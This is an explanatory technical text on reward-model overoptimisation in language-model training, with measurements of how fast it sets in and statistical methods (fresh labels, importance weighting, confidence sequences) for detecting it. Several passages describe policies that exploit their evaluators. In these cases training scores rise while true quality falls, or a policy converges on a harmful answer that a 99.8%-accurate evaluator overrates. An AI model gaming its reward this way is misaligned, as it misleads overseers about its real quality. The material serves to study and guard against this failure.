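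Aouad and colleagues propose a formula for how the gain from using a proxy evaluator grows with the number of comparisons it is trained on. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion and learn from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They had each proxy pick the best of N outputs, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the gold model's score for the pick. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly linearly with √ln(M), where M is the number of training comparisons. This formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation, although for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish it from growth with ln(M).

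Their theory gives the same growth rate. A policy's gain is at most of order √K, because a small divergence K permits only limited selection. It is also at most of order √ln(sM), where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, because the comparisons contain information about only a limited number of responses. The divergence should therefore be close to ln(sM), so a hundredfold increase in training comparisons justifies raising K by only ln(100) ≈ 4.6. The researchers tested the formula with best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but not yet with human labels or actual policy training.

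Overoptimisation also appears in current training methods. In *rubric-based* training, a judge scores each response against a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical run in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy optimised against a specially trained judge that reasons before its verdict reached a gold Elo rating (computed from pairwise wins) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy optimised against a reasoning judge without special training was at 542. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, the specially trained judge produced the better policy throughout.

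Some evaluators stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward is the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. The researchers calibrated the judge on answers from four other models, froze it, and trained Qwen3-1.7B against it. They checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. It could still have learned to do so in a longer run.

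### Low error and high regret

In 2024, Fluri and co-authors proved that a reward model with low error on its data distribution can still produce a policy with high *regret*, meaning a large loss of true reward compared with the best policy. For a given distribution that covers every possible output, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, a reward model can achieve that error on some distributions and still produce a policy with high regret.

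Suppose one harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the test answers and the evaluator gives it the highest score. The answer appears in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so the evaluator can still be 99.8% accurate. But a policy that maximises the score writes the harmful answer every time. Ruling out this failure through accuracy alone would require an error rate below 0.2%, or below two in a million if the answer appears once in a million. Language models can write a huge number of outputs that are even rarer.

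Fluri and co-authors show that similar problems remain if training penalises divergence from the original policy. In the example, a policy that always writes the harmful answer diverges from the original by only ln(1,000) = 6.9.

The theorem is about what can happen. For training data, low connectivity is a similar warning.

### Does accuracy predict the trained policy's quality?

A reward model's benchmark score usually predicts how well it works for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and other skills. The models' average results across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N.

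Reward model accuracy is less closely correlated with policy quality in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the ground truth for judging the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained against reward models of similar accuracy could differ considerably in quality.

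Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of their reward models. The benchmark score identified the worst reward models, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts, and dropped most when they started from different versions of the same base model. A good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee a good result in training either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but two led to rapid deterioration under PPO.

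Benchmarks also differ in how well they predict policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on its own benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of judges' verdicts on one benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality. A stricter score that also checks the judge's reasoning had a correlation of 0.95.

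The link is weak partly because accuracy ignores the size of score differences. Policy gradient methods make an output more probable if it scores above the policy's average. If the policy's usual outputs all get nearly the same score, the policy changes very slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues showed this by shrinking the differences between the gold model's scores without changing their order. Policies trained with this perfectly accurate reward model improved more slowly than policies trained with reward models that correctly ranked only about two thirds of the pairs of the policy's outputs.

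Across their reward models, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation partly reflects the perfectly accurate model, which they designed to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. They also note that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to overoptimisation, which matters more in longer runs.

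Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to account for how much each ranking error harms training. The adjusted measures usually predicted policy quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to reject poor reward models. To choose among good ones, a developer has to train policies with them and have people assess the results.

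### Labelling the current policy's outputs

The most direct remedy is to label outputs sampled the way the system will use them, which for best-of-64 means the answers the evaluator picked. Showing that at most 5% of these picks are seriously overrated takes 59 labels with no failures, compared with 3,834 on ordinary outputs. Fewer labels are enough because they measure the selected answers directly, with no allowance for the worst case. The result applies only to the policy, value of N and mix of prompts that were tested.

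The same count works for a policy trained with reinforcement learning, whatever its divergence. A developer who plans five checks during training can divide the allowed probability of a wrong conclusion by five. Each check then needs 90 labels without a failure, or 450 in all. Estimating the evaluator's error on pairs from the current policy to within 5 points takes the usual 738 comparisons for each version of the policy. Protections against adaptive reuse of labels don't replace this step, because a policy can exploit the evaluator without access to the held-out labels.

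Experiments also favour training the evaluator on the policy's own outputs. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained evaluators on answers from three models. Every evaluator improved on validation data similar to its training data, but those trained on answers from models other than the policy did not improve performance on the final task.

Wen and colleagues found that taking test responses from the policy's starting model didn't consistently improve predictions of which reward model would produce the best policy. But they were studying how to choose a reward model, and an evaluator's error rate on the optimised policy's outputs still has to be measured on those outputs.

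### Reweighting old labels

If new labels are too expensive, a developer can reweight the old ones. Each old output gets a weight w, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This method is called *importance weighting*, and w is the *density ratio*. Language models can compute the probability of any text, so finding w requires no labels.

Suppose half of 1,000 labelled outputs are short and half are long. The evaluator is wrong on 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones, so its measured error is 20%. If 90% of the new policy's outputs are long, and the policies are otherwise alike, short outputs get a weight of 0.2 and long ones get a weight of 1.8. The reweighted error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%.

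Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is approximately

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 610. The effective size falls quickly as the divergence, K, grows. For large samples, n labels have an effective size of at most n·e^(−K), so at K = 5, 1,000 labelled outputs are equivalent to no more than seven. For comparisons, the weight is the product of the two responses' density ratios, which doubles the divergence. Even at K = 1 for each response, 1,000 comparisons have an effective size of at most 135.

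For best-of-N, the weight depends only on how highly an output scores among the policy's answers to the same prompt. If scores have no ties, the effective size is n(2N − 1)/N².

| N | Value of 1,000 old labels | Old labels equivalent to 738 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 1,687 |
| 16 | 121 | 6,095 |
| 64 | 31 | 23,802 |

Reweighting is therefore useful after a small change, or when the developer already has a very large labelled set. At K = 5, matching 738 new labels would take at least 110,000 old ones. The computed effective sample size can also be misleadingly high, because the outputs with the largest weights are often too rare to appear in the old sample. Reweighting also cannot reveal a new failure if the old sample contains no examples of it.

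The same weights can help retrain the evaluator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old outputs is generally not the best fit to the new ones, even with unlimited data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this to the form of the trained policy. If training fully maximises the reward minus a penalty of b times the divergence, the weight is proportional to e^(reward/b), so the highest-scoring outputs, which include the most overrated ones, get the most weight.

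### Monitoring with confidence sequences

A policy in training changes continuously, so a developer may want to check the evaluator's error after every batch of labels and stop when it gets too high. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for these repeated checks. If the developer computes a 95% interval after every 100 labels, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the first ten will miss the true error.

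A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the developer looks. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. One version follows from Hoeffding's proof, in which the average of e^(λn(p̂ − p) − λ²n/8) is at most 1, where p is now the evaluator's error rate. As labels arrive, this quantity behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are never in their favour. Ville's inequality of 1939 shows that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Averaging over many values of λ then gives a margin that holds after every label:

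(1/n) · √( (n/4 + 28) · ln( (n/4 + 28) / (28δ²) ) ).

The developer has to fix the number 28 in advance. When δ is 5%, this value makes the margin nearly as narrow as possible at around 900 labels. The margin reaches 5 points after 922 labels, compared with 738 for a single planned look, so allowing unlimited looks requires about 25% more labels. Early looks are less precise, with a margin of 18.7 points after 100 labels, compared with 13.6 for a single look planned at that point.

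If the policy changes during monitoring, the sequence covers the average error over all outputs labelled so far, which can hide a recent change. Suppose the evaluator's error is 20% for the first 1,000 labels and then jumps to 30%. The lower limit typically takes about 610 more labels to rise above 20%, or about 260 if the developer starts a new sequence when the policy changes. Each new sequence has its own failure probability, so five sequences with a combined failure probability of 5% need about 1,276 labels each for a 5-point margin.

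Unlabelled signals can help the developer decide when to collect labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between evaluators, and outputs that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks. Whenever one of these signals changes, the developer can label more outputs without invalidating the confidence sequence, as long as those outputs are a random sample of what the policy is producing at the time. Labelling only the suspicious outputs would help find failures but would overstate how common they are.
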